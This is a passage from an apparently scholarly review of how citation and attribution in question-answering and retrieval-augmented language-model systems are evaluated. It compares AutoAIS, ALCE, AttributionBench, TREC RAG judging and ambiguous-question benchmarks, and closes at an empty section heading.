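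Even for whole systems, automatic scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still get the differences between systems wrong. AutoAIS scores were 2 to 7 points below the human ratings for every system that searched with BM25, but mostly within 2 points of them for systems with dense search. The best system with dense search beat the best retrieve-then-read system with BM25 by 17 points in the human ratings and by 23 in the AutoAIS scores.

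The AutoAIS score is much less trustworthy when the system has already used AutoAIS to choose its sources. Suppose none of 50 retrieved paragraphs supports an answer, and AutoAIS wrongly accepts 2 percent of such paragraphs. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that it will accept at least one of the 50. The system then cites that paragraph, and AutoAIS makes the same mistake again when it scores the answer. Bohnet and colleagues therefore published only human ratings for the versions that chose paragraphs this way, and those ratings were lower than the AutoAIS scores would have predicted. The same problem inflated the gain in ALCE when a program kept the best-scoring of four answers.

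### Citation recall and precision

AutoAIS gives one verdict per answer, but a longer answer can have several citations in each sentence. For the ALCE benchmark, Gao, Yen and colleagues defined two scores based on an entailment model of the same kind. Let s be a sentence, C the set of passages it cites, and φ(p, s) a function that is 1 if the model finds that text p entails s, and 0 otherwise. Then

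recall of s = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

where φ(C, s) means that the model reads all the cited passages joined together. A citation c is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without c:

c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision of c = 1 if the recall of s is 1 and c is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise

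An answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences, and its citation precision is the average over its citations.

Take an invented answer with three sentences and four citations. "George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*" cites passages 1 and 2. "The album came out in November 1968" cites passage 1. "He was 27 when it came out" cites passage 3. Passage 1 gives the title and release date of Harrison's debut. Passage 2 is about the Beatles in 1968 and doesn't mention the album. Passage 3 gives his age as 27 at the release of a later album, *All Things Must Pass*. With the sentences rewritten to stand alone, the scores are:

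| Sentence | Recall | Citation | Precision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solo album | 1 | Passage 1 | 1 | enough alone |
| | | Passage 2 | 0 | redundant: passage 1 is enough without it |
| Release date | 1 | Passage 1 | 1 | enough alone |
| Age | 0 | Passage 3 | 0 | misleading: it concerns another album |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and citation precision is 2/4, or 0.5. If the evaluator skips the rewriting, the model compares passage 3 with "He was 27 when it came out" and may well classify that sentence as supported. Recall would then rise to 1 and precision to 0.75, although Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

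If passage 2 had also named *Wonderwall Music* as Harrison's first solo album, citing it would still be unnecessary, but the citation's precision would be 1. Gao, Yen and colleagues deliberately allow this because people often cite several sources for the same point, and readers may want more than one for something like medical advice.

When each passage supports only part of a sentence, this definition can count two passages as irrelevant even though the sentence needs one of them. Suppose a sentence contains two facts, passage A supports the first, and passages B and C each support the second. B counts as irrelevant because A and C still support the sentence without it, and C counts as irrelevant for the same reason. Only A counts as relevant, so precision is 1/3.

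In the ALCE study, the program's results matched human raters' judgments in 85.1 percent of cases for recall and 77.6 percent for precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because the raters could mark a citation as partial support, and they counted such a citation as precise if the sentence had full support overall.

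Citation scores also have to be used with other measures. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that a system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. They detect this by measuring fluency and correctness separately, and RARR's evaluation does so by measuring how much of the original text is kept.

### How often automatic judges are right

Training a better judge requires many labelled examples, and people are slow to produce them. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, made artificial ones from question-answering datasets. A question, its correct answer and the matching passage form a supported example. Changing the answer, or the matching words in the passage, creates a contradiction. Replacing the passage with one that lacks the answer creates an example with too little evidence. When they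 checked 50 of the artificial test examples by hand, 84 percent had the right label.

The AttrScore framework separates two ways a citation can fail to support a claim. Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31 percent, but the page it cited gives 3.81 percent. AttrScore labels this citation *contradictory*. If the page had covered the right subject but lacked the figure, the label would be *extrapolatory*. A reader can dismiss a contradicted claim but should look for other evidence if the cited page merely lacks the information.

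Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, combined seven human-labelled datasets into one test with two labels, attributable and not attributable, in equal numbers. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, on which random guessing gets about 50. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 77.7 on the four datasets it had trained on and 81.9 on three new ones. The average hides large differences between datasets:

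| Judge | Short answers from Wikipedia | Long answers to ELI5 questions | Answers by search engines | Questions written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model used in AutoAIS | 85.2 | 80.4 | 68.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 82.2 | 80.2 | 71.7 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 83.9 | 83.9 | 82.0 | 61.1 |
| FLAN-T5 (11 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 83.4 | 86.9 | 81.7 | 61.8 |

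The entailment model did best on short answers from the study by Bohnet and colleagues that found the 0.96 correlation. It did barely better than guessing on the experts' questions. So the evidence for AutoAIS comes from the material it handles best, and that evidence doesn't apply to difficult professional subjects.

Changing the instructions for GPT-3.5 hardly improved its accuracy. Stricter instructions mostly made it wrongly accept fewer claims and wrongly reject more. Giving it the user's question as well as the claim didn't help either, because it then tended to reject claims that the source supported but that didn't answer the question.

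Li, Yue and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In 66 percent of them, the model missed a detail or drew the wrong inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man became a traitor to the Party, although the source only described him as a leader who fell out of favour with the regime. Another 26.8 percent arose because the human annotators had read whole web pages, while the model had only the extracts they copied out.

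One example shows how hard it is to settle on the right label. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the source, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a match "24 years earlier". The annotators labelled the claim attributable, GPT-3.5 rejected it, and the researchers concluded that nobody could infer it from this extract. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the extract does support the claim for anyone who does the subtraction and knows which finals it means.

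### Claims that need several sources

AttributionBench doesn't separate claims that need one source from claims that need several. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CAQA, a test of about 161,000 examples that makes this distinction. They started from a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "subject, relation, object". For each question they found the facts that lead to the answer and had ChatGPT rewrite them as passages. Deleting one of the facts gives passages that only partly support the answer. Replacing the answer with something else of the same type gives a contradiction, and using unrelated facts gives irrelevant passages. Because the facts are known, people don't have to label the examples.

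The sources can combine in different ways. In a *union*, each source independently supports part of the answer. In an *intersection*, several sources describe the same thing, and it takes all of them to identify it. In a *concatenation*, the sources form a chain, as when one names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace.

Hu and colleagues tested 25 automatic judges. Without fine-tuning, all of them were bad at recognizing partial support. For example, a passage that lists Heath Ledger in the cast of *10 Things I Hate About You* but doesn't name his role only partially supports the claim that he plays Patrick. GPT models had the most trouble with chains and intersections, and other open models had the most trouble with unions.

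After fine-tuning on CAQA, most of the language models scored above 90 percent on every label. They would probably score lower on real citations, because the same procedure produced both the training and the test examples, and a model can learn patterns specific to that procedure. The fine-tuned models also beat earlier specialized judges on a dataset from another source, so they had learned something more general.

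### Language models as judges at TREC

The largest comparison of a language model with human judges comes from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation of search systems organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its 2024 track on answers with citations, NIST's judges and GPT-4o rated 45 submissions on 36 questions. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 11,000 human judgements. For each one, a judge compared a sentence with the first passage it cites and graded the support as full, partial or none. GPT-4o's instructions recommended the "according to" test from AIS.

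On 22 questions, the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's grades:

| Grade | Human judges (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8 | 46.1 |
| Partial support | 24.5 | 35.9 |
| No support | 34.7 | 18.0 |

The grades matched in 56 percent of cases. Two judges who assigned grades at random in these proportions would match in about 34 percent, so the agreement is better than chance but modest (a kappa of about 0.33). GPT-4o was also more lenient, finding no support about half as often as the human judges did. On the other 14 questions, the judges saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Some of that increase may have come from judges going along with the grade they had already seen.

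GPT-4o agreed with people much more closely on the ranking of systems than on single sentences. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was above 0.79, so people and GPT-4o put about nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. AutoAIS was also better at ranking systems than at judging single sentences.

The original human judgements may not be a reliable standard, though. In a follow-up on the disagreements, another person reassessed 537 randomly chosen pairs of sentence and passage, and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original human judges (0.07). Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The result suggests that many of GPT-4o's apparent mistakes were human ones, but a kappa of 0.27 is still low, and it is based on one person's judgement.

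The 2025 track made the task harder, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. Systems received requests of two or three sentences that covered several subjects, and wrote replies of up to 400 words. The organizers again checked each sentence against its cited document and compared automatic labels with human ones.

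Small models trained to judge whether a source supports a claim can outperform general ones. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) lists F1 scores on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims with sources. Two specialized models, MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) and ClearCheck (8 billion), score 81.2 and about 84, while GPT-4o-mini scores 69.8. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

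MiniCheck and ClearCheck give only a yes or no, which doesn't help anyone correct the claim. SEVA, with 3 billion parameters, also matches the relevant words in the claim and the source, writes out its reasoning, and names the type of error, such as an inflated number or a swapped name. For now it is less accurate, scoring 69.0, well below the two specialized models. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to SEVA having about a tenth as much training data. They also found that training a larger version on its weak points raised its score on one test by 14.9 points and lowered it on another by 12.4. A judge that does well on one kind of text may therefore do badly on another.

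### Is support enough?

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that entailment is a poor measure of citation quality even when the judge makes no mistakes. One objection is that the judge sees only the cited passages. If a system explains inertia and cites a science-fiction film script, the script may entail the explanation and earn full marks, even though the search also returned a physics textbook. Conversely, a citation that only partly supports a claim gets a precision of zero, even when no better source exists and the citation helps a reader more than none would.

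In their alternative, the judge sees the question, the whole answer and everything the search returned. Annotators first decided where each sentence came from. Then they proposed edits, such as deleting a misleading citation or adding a more credible one, and rated the citations from 1 to 5. Agreement on the ratings was good (alpha 0.774). A program based on GPT-4o follows the same steps. These are the correlations between three automatic scores and the human ratings:

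| Automatic score | Single sentences | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS, citation recall | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o judging support | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CiteEval's program | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The comparison favours CiteEval's program because the human raters followed the same guidelines as the program and considered credibility and redundancy, which AutoAIS was never meant to measure. More than 60 percent of the improvement on single sentences, and nearly 70 percent on whole answers, comes from replacing AutoAIS with a GPT-4o judge that assesses support better and excuses sentences that need no source.

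### Choices that change the score

Two valid evaluations can give the same answer very different scores, largely because they rate different units of text. Rashkin and colleagues rate a whole response, partly because individually accurate sentences can mislead in the wrong order. ALCE and TREC rate sentences, and some newer systems rate single facts. If each answer has ten sentences and 90 percent of a system's sentences are supported, the system scores 90 percent by sentence but only about 35 percent by whole answer, assuming that the failures are independent.

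How partial support is scored matters nearly as much. TREC gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. With these weights, the human grades from 2024 average 53 percent and GPT-4o's average 64 percent. If partial support had a weight of 0, the averages would be 41 and 46 percent, and with a weight of 1 they would be 65 and 82 percent. The difference between the human judges and GPT-4o therefore ranges from 5 to 17 points, depending on the weight given to partial support.

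TREC's 2024 rules count sentences without citations as unsupported, which lowers recall but not precision. The 2025 overview by Upadhyay and colleagues includes a sample answer about sport and society in which four of the 13 sentences have no citations. Even if all its citations were perfect, the 2024 rules would give it a recall of only 0.69. One of the four is an introduction that mostly restates the question, and penalizing it seems unfair. Another makes a factual claim about the underrepresentation of Black women in some sports, which clearly needs a source.

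Xu and colleagues do not require citations for sentences that restate the question, reason from earlier sentences or come from the model's memory. These made up 13 percent of the sentences in their data. Exempting restatements makes sense, but exempting statements made from memory is harder to defend. One of their examples gives the chemical formula of phenol when the retrieved passages contain only its molar mass. The system had nothing to cite for the formula, but a reader would want a source for it.

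They also compute a version of the score that leaves out every sentence without a citation, since users of a search engine see only the cited sources. This changes which model comes first. When uncited sentences that need a source count against a model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scores 0.909 and GPT-4o scores 0.898. When all uncited sentences are left out, GPT-4o leads by 0.949 to 0.926. Leaving them out also raises the score of LongCite-8B, a model fine-tuned to cite, from 0.559 to 0.846.

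Finally, the score depends on how much of the source the judge reads. ALCE uses passages of 100 words, so a correct citation can fail because the supporting sentence is in the next passage. In 2024, TREC's judges read only the first passage cited for each sentence, because systems could cite up to 20 and the budget didn't cover reading them all. In the George Harrison example, they would not have read the redundant passage 2, and if they found no support for his age, precision would be 0.67 instead of 0.5. Reading only the first passage also penalizes a system that cites a separate passage for each half of a sentence, since the first passage alone can earn only partial support.

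## Why were these methods tested mainly on questions with one answer?

A citation score also depends on which questions the system has to answer. In *Adaptive Question Answering*, Shaier, Kobren and Ogren (2024) criticized earlier researchers for testing models that cite sources only on easy questions, writing that "they only focus on unambiguous setting, where only one answer exists". Their examples are Bohnet and colleagues, Slobodkin and colleagues, and a 2023 work cited as "Gao et al." They add that nobody had tested citing models on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and that no earlier research had studied ambiguous questions and citations together.

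Many real questions have more than one supported answer. If a user asks who the president of the United States is, a search can return documents from different years that name different people. Researchers who test a system only on questions with one answer can't tell whether it would cite one of those documents and ignore the rest.

### Checking the criticism against the datasets

"Gao et al., 2023" could refer to either RARR or the ALCE benchmark, because both have a first author named Gao and appeared in conference proceedings that year. Of the two, Shaier and colleagues list only RARR in their references. They also omit ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions that ALCE uses. Slobodkin and colleagues list both RARR and ALCE, and use ALCE's method as a baseline.

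The table covers the works that Shaier and colleagues name and three others from before their criticism. It leaves out side experiments.

| System or benchmark | Test material | What counts as a good answer | One right answer assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | ELI5 | a helpful explanation | no |
| GopherCite (2022) | Natural Questions | a short fact | yes |
| | ELI5 | a helpful explanation | no |
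| RARR (2022) | Natural Questions | a passage about a short fact | yes |
| | StrategyQA | yes or no, with reasoning | yes |
| | QReCC | the next reply in a conversation | mostly |
| Attributed question answering (2022) | Natural Questions | a short fact | yes |
| ALCE (2023) | ASQA | a short answer for each reading of the question | no |
| | QAMPARI | a list of names | no |
| | ELI5 | a helpful explanation | no |
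| Attribute First, then Generate (2024) | sets of news articles | a good summary | no |
| | questions with long answers | a helpful answer | no |

The criticism fits Bohnet and colleagues best. They used only Natural Questions, and every system had to return one short answer with one paragraph.

The criticism also fits the main tests of RARR fairly well, except for the part about combining facts. StrategyQA questions need several steps of reasoning. One of the test passages concludes that Edmund Hillary would find Mount Wycheproof easy to climb, because it is 70 metres high and he had climbed Everest, at 8,848 metres. The question has one answer, but checking it requires a source for each mountain. Gao and colleagues also tried RARR on harder material, including explanations of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The automatic attribution score rose by 3 to 5 points there,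 depending on the field, and hardly at all on ELI5. So they did test open-ended questions, and reported that RARR did badly on them.

The criticism applies poorly to Slobodkin and colleagues, since neither a news summary nor a long answer has a single right version. But their questions were not a hard test of disagreement. They took answers that people had checked in an earlier study of search engines and kept only those that raters had found useful and that contained no unsupported statements, which left 45 questions for the test set.

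ALCE is a counterexample to the criticism. Gao, Yen and colleagues chose questions that need long answers, cover several aspects and draw on several sources. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA's questions are ambiguous, QAMPARI's call for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appears, and ELI5's include how student loans affect getting a mortgage.

But ASQA is the only one of these datasets about ambiguous questions. A question asking for Gong Li's films has only one reading, and all the correct entries belong in the same list. ALCE also scores answers and citations separately, so it doesn't measure whether each answer to an ambiguous question has its own source. None of the datasets in the table is built around sources that contradict each other. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap for RARR and suggest that some applications need a stricter definition of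 attribution, under which a source must support the claim and no source may contradict it.

Researchers had tested citation on ambiguous questions before, though rarely, so Shaier and colleagues are wrong that nobody had done so. It would have been more accurate to write that earlier tests didn't match each answer to its source.

### The single answer was partly an assumption

Most of the rows marked "yes" in the table come from Natural Questions, and many questions in that dataset have more than one answer. In 2020, researchers published AmbigQA, for which annotators looked for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Natural Questions and found more than half of them ambiguous. When a question had several answers, the annotators rewrote it once for each answer, so that each version had only one.

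AmbigQA took its questions from Natural Questions, and ASQA took its questions from AmbigQA, so the same Google searches appear in tests of both kinds. Three of the five datasets that Shaier and colleagues built also derive from Natural Questions. In ASQA, "When did the US break away from England?" has two answers, the declaration of July 1776 and the treaty of September 1783. If a test stores only one of those dates, a system that gives the other is marked wrong.

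Bohnet and colleagues chose 1,000 questions at random from Natural Questions. If the AmbigQA figure holds for their sample, more than 500 of those questions were ambiguous, but the task never required more than one answer to a question.

The figure of more than half depends on what counts as ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if it has two valid answers that can't both be true under a single reading. This includes "What is the capital of Georgia?", because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta of the US state, but excludes "Where is the Colosseum?", because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. AmbigQA treats a question about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine as ambiguous because its answers include a peak, a state and a country, though these all describe the same place.

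Lee and colleagues relabelled 1,679 questions from AmbigQA by this definition and found 414 of them ambiguous, or 25 percent. Another 206 had been labelled ambiguous before but didn't meet the stricter definition, so at least a third of the earlier ambiguity labels in this sample were dropped. They selected the questions for a new benchmark, so the 25 percent isn't an estimate for Natural Questions as a whole.

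The stricter definition is better for deciding when a system should ask the user what they mean, but the looser count is more relevant for judging a test with stored answers. If the stored answer to the bristlecone pine question is the peak, a system that names the state gets no credit, even though the question has only one meaning.

### Why exact match and attribution disagree

Researchers usually score answers to Natural Questions by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if its wording matches a stored reference answer. Bohnet and colleagues reported this score alongside human ratings of attribution. Across their systems, exact match had a correlation of only 0.45 with the human ratings, compared with 0.96 for AutoAIS. The PaLM model that named its own source even scored higher on exact match than the best retrieve-then-read system (50.1 percent against 41.1), although far fewer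 of its answers were attributable.

Bohnet and colleagues examined the disagreements by hand and found several causes. They give an example of each:

| Cause | Question | Stored answers | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording | Who does Marge's voice on *The Simpsons*? | Julie Deborah Kavner | Julie Kavner |
| Outdated reference | When did Clemson last win the national championship? | 2016 | 2018 |
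| Several valid answers | Where did the tea in the Boston Tea Party come from? | England; East India Company | China |

In all three cases, the system attached a Wikipedia paragraph that supports its answer. The one about the Boston Tea Party describes a law that let the East India Company sell Chinese tea in the American colonies.

The stored answers to that question include both a place and a company, so even the reference has more than one answer. The question may not be ambiguous under Lee and colleagues' definition, since the tea could have been grown in China and shipped to Boston from England for the company, but exact match still rejects "China" as an answer.

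The correlation of 0.45 doesn't measure how many questions have several answers. Bohnet and colleagues don't report how often each cause occurred, and two of the three causes can affect a question that has only one answer at any given time. Such errors also lower the correlation only when they reduce some systems' scores more than others'.

Exact match also does not check the citation, and no improvement to the stored answers could change that. When the retrieve-then-read system cited the top search result instead of a paragraph that contains the answer, its attribution score fell 12 points, but its exact-match score stayed at 53.3.

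### Attribution does not need a stored answer

The usual test compares a system's answer with a reference. If g(x) is the system's answer to question x, y is the stored answer and L measures how closely two answers agree, the score on n questions is

score = (1/n) × the sum of L(g(x), y)

The attribution score replaces L(g(x), y) with the raters' judgment of whether the cited paragraph supports the model's answer, so it doesn't use the stored answer y. A rater needs only the question, the model's answer and the paragraph, so "China" and "England" can both pass if each comes with a paragraph that supports it.

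Bohnet and colleagues first remark about the task that many questions probably have a large set of correct pairs of answer and paragraph. Several paragraphs may support the same answer. The answers may also differ, because people can phrase the same answer differently, hold different opinions or read the question differently. Bohnet and colleagues doubted that anyone could list enough of the acceptable pairs in advance.

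Natural Questions marks only one paragraph for each answer, although others on Wikipedia may support it too. KILT, a later project, paid crowdworkers to mark more, which raised the average to 1.57 paragraphs per answer. Bohnet and colleagues warn that tests with stored answers may seriously underestimate how well systems perform, and that measuring by how much would require a large human evaluation.

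Gao and colleagues make a similar point about RARR. Earlier tests of text revision often compared the result with a reference revision, which exists only for a few specialized kinds of text. Gao and colleagues scored attribution and preservation without a reference, so they could test RARR on many more kinds of text.

Scoring attribution didn't restrict researchers to questions with one answer, but it doesn't reward a system for giving all the answers either. If "China" and "England" are both correct, a system that replies only "China" and cites a paragraph that supports it gets full marks. A supported answer is usually complete when the question has only one right answer, but when there are several, the evaluator has to go back to a stored list of answers to notice that one is missing.

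Gao, Yen and colleagues had to solve this problem separately for each dataset in ALCE. For ASQA, a program counts how many of the stored short answers appear word for word in the system's answer. For QAMPARI, it compares the system's list with the stored one, and any five correct names earn full marks for recall, because users often want only a few examples. ELI5 has no short answers, so the researchers had InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, write three claims for each question. An entailment model then checks whether each claim follows from the system's answer.

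These solutions have some of the same difficulties. A text that names Julie Kavner still fails to match "Julie Deborah Kavner", and three claims can't cover everything a good explanation might include. ALCE shows that researchers could test citation on questions with several answers, but only with a rougher measure of whether the answers were right.

### The reasons researchers gave

WebGPT and GopherCite had both answered open-ended questions from ELI5 before anyone defined attributed question answering. Bohnet and colleagues then deliberately narrowed the task to questions with one answer, so researchers didn't start with single answers and work up to harder questions.

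"Attributed Question Answering" focused on question answering because it was "perhaps the simplest information-seeking application", which made it easier to evaluate. The researchers wanted to compare designs systematically because they considered existing systems promising but found it hard to learn from them what worked. They thought that attribution wasn't yet well understood even in question answering. Their working hypothesis was that progress on short answers would extend to longer and more complex text, and they listed other datasets and long answers as future work.

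The other two groups that Shaier and colleagues criticize had different reasons. Gao and colleagues wanted variety because they intended RARR to work on any text. They picked Natural Questions for its range of facts, StrategyQA for its chains of reasoning, and QReCC for replies that depend on an earlier conversation. Slobodkin and colleagues needed texts in which someone had already matched each sentence to the part of the source that supports it, because they trained and tuned their models on such matches. Neither group mentions single answers as a reason for its choice.

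### Reasons that seem likely

Natural Questions had other advantages that probably mattered too, although none of the researchers gives them as reasons for choosing it. One is that its labelled examples already contained a question, a short answer and usually the supporting paragraph, which is almost exactly what attributed question answering requires. By contrast, ALCE's three datasets had no examples of answers with citations, so Gao, Yen and colleagues could offer no training data with it.

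Timing may also have contributed, since ASQA and QAMPARI both appeared in 2022, the same year as RARR and attributed question answering. Bohnet and colleagues cite ASQA as an example of the long answers they hoped to study later.

Researchers probably also chose these questions so that they could compare their results with earlier work. Bohnet and colleagues say they reported exact match for this reason, and comparing those scores requires a dataset that earlier work also used. Gao and colleagues also needed stored answers for RARR, to check whether a revised passage still led to the right answer.

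Cost certainly affected the size of the tests. Bohnet and colleagues limited their human evaluation to 1,000 questions because of it. They still published human scores for 19 versions of their systems, with five raters per question, which makes about 95,000 ratings. Working at their average speeds, Rashkin and colleagues' annotators would need about 1,900 hours to produce that many ratings for conversational answers and about 7,000 hours for news summaries.

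That argument strongly supports using questions with short answers, but it gives less reason to use only questions with one answer. The two dates for American independence are also short, and a rater could check each against its own paragraph. Rating both would take perhaps twice as much work as rating one, but still much less than rating a news summary. Finding all the answers takes more work than rating them, but AmbigQA's annotators had already done that for thousands of questions in 2020.

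### Did progress carry over?

The working hypothesis of Bohnet and colleagues has held up better for evaluation than for systems. In ALCE, an entailment model's outputs for long answers agreed reasonably well with human ratings. Systems carried over to long answers less easily, as RARR's failure on ELI5 shows. But ELI5 differs from Natural Questions in several ways, so we can't tell how much of that failure came from questions having more than one good answer.

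Bohnet and colleagues' first remark about the task described questions that have different answers depending on how they are read, but their list of the complications they expected in longer text didn't include such questions. A system answering one has to find every answer and attach the right source to each, and a test that accepts one supported answer can't measure whether it does.

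## What happens when a question has several right answers?

"Who played Warden Hodges in *Dad's Army*?" has two right answers. Bill Pertwee played the air-raid warden in the British television comedy, and Martin Savage played him in the 2016 film. The question comes from AmbigQA-Cite, one of the datasets that Shaier and colleagues built to test citation on ambiguous questions. The model gets two documents, each naming one of the actors. With no special instructions, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 named only Pertwee.

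If the model had also cited the document about Pertwee, its reply would have received a full attribution score, because support scores don't penalize missing answers. But someone who had just watched the film would have got the wrong name, along with a sound source for it.

### Counting the missing answers

ALCE scores a response to an ASQA question by the share of stored short answers that appear in it, so naming only Pertwee would score 0.5. Its rule for QAMPARI is more lenient, because five correct answers are enough for full recall. If an actress made 30 films, a system can leave out 25 of them and still get full recall.

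Shaier and colleagues introduced two measures. Accuracy at K is the share of questions for which the output contains at least K of the stored answers. Citation accuracy is the share of stored answer-source pairs that appear in the output, such as "According to Document 1 the answer is Bill Pertwee". Unlike ALCE's scores, citation accuracy measures whether each answer is attributed to its own document.

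The table shows scores for four invented replies to the *Dad's Army* question, assuming that each document clearly supports its own actor and that each name gets its own sentence.

| Reply | Citation recall | Short-answer recall | Accuracy at 1 | Accuracy at 2 | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pertwee, citing document 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both actors, each with the right document | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
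| Both actors, both citing document 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both actors cited correctly, plus a wrong third name | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reply that leaves out Savage gets the same citation accuracy as one that cites the wrong document for him, so citation accuracy has to be read together with accuracy at 2. A more serious gap, shown by the last reply, is that neither of the new measures penalizes a wrong extra name, so a model could score well by listing every name it finds.

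*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark for questions with lists as answers, penalizes wrong answers added to right ones. It combines precision and recall, and puts replies that contain every right answer plus a wrong one in a separate category. For example, answering "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup counts as a failure.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

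The first results for citation on questions with several answers come from the ALCE tests by Gao, Yen and colleagues.

| Model | ASQA: answer recall | ASQA: citation recall | QAMPARI: answer recall | QAMPARI: precision | QAMPARI: citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT, from memory, then cited | 38.3 | 26.7 | 32.9 | 19.8 | 10.0 |
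| GPT-4, 5 passages | 41.3 | 68.5 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 29.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), 5 passages | 41.5 | 62.9 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 15.1 |

On ASQA, GPT-4 and ChatGPT supported about 70 percent of their sentences but gave only about 40 percent of the right answers. This was partly because the top five passages from the search lacked many of the answers, but the models also missed answers that the passages did contain. Giving ChatGPT more than one passage barely improved its answer recall. GPT-4 made somewhat better use of the additional passages.

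QAMPARI was much harder. ChatGPT named more of the right entities when it answered from memory than when it was given five passages, but it had sources for only a tenth of them. With so few passages, a model has to either leave out some answers or give answers that its sources don't support.

These scores are now dated, but researchers still use them as baselines. *FineRef* (2026), for example, includes the 2023 results of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

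### Five datasets and five open models

Shaier and colleagues, who had criticized earlier tests for assuming that each question has one answer, made five datasets out of three existing ones. For AmbigQA-Cite, they took ambiguous questions with exactly two answers and found a passage for each answer that didn't contain the other answer.

Two more datasets come from DisentQA, which has clear questions and pairs passages with copies in which another name replaces the answer. DisentQA-DupliCite uses these near-identical passages as they are, and DisentQA-ParaCite uses versions reworded by ChatGPT. The last two datasets come from the multi-document questions of HotpotQA. A small language model filled in two alternative answers for each question, making three in total. One dataset has up to six documents per question, and the other adds irrelevant ones for a total of up to 14.

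The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2 and two other open models, MPT-7B and Falcon-7B. Their main prompt, which they call conflict-aware, warns the model that the texts may conflict and shows it examples of answers in the "According to Document 1" form. They also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains small added components and leaves the original weights alone. In a third approach, the model sees one document at a time and answers once for each, so the source of every answer is known. These are the shares of AmbigQA-Cite questions for which the models gave both answers:

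| Model | Question and documents only (%) | One document at a time (%) | Three conflict-aware examples (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.1 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 3.2 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.3 | 25.8 | 35.4 | – |
| MPT-7B | 0.0 | 21.5 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.0 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 19.3 |

Three examples raised the share of questions for which the largest model gave both answers from 4.3 to 35.4 percent. It gave at least one answer to 74.1 percent of the questions, so on average it produced about 55 percent of the stored answers. Its citation accuracy was only 48.3 percent because that measure counts missing answers as errors. Nearly nine in ten of the answers it did produce came with the right document, so this model found it harder to produce the second answer than to cite it.

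Without instructions, every model scored zero for citation accuracy, but that says little about their ability, because nobody had asked them to cite anything.

When the largest Llama had to answer separately for each document, it couldn't stop after the first answer, but it still gave both answers to only about a quarter of the questions. So stopping early explains only some of the omissions. In other cases the model must have missed the answer in the document or worded it differently from the stored answer.

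Fine-tuning made the models less accurate on questions with no conflict. The 7-billion-parameter Llama gave the right answer 84.8 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 64.3 percent afterwards, and Falcon-7B fell from 71.1 to 46.3 percent. Every training question had conflicting answers, and Shaier and colleagues suggest mixing in ordinary ones. The conflict-aware prompt lowered the same Llama model's accuracy only to 84.1 percent. But this test checks only whether the right answer appears, so it would not penalize a model for adding an invented second answer.

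The HotpotQA versions show how much irrelevant documents matter. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama gave all three stored answers to 62 percent of questions without them and to 2.3 percent with them. Its citation accuracy fell from 67.3 to 2.0 percent. The models had trained only on the version without irrelevant documents, which probably made the drop worse. (At least one figure in the harder test must be wrong, because fine-tuned Falcon-7B supposedly gave three answers more often than it gave two.)

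### When the second answer is a false name

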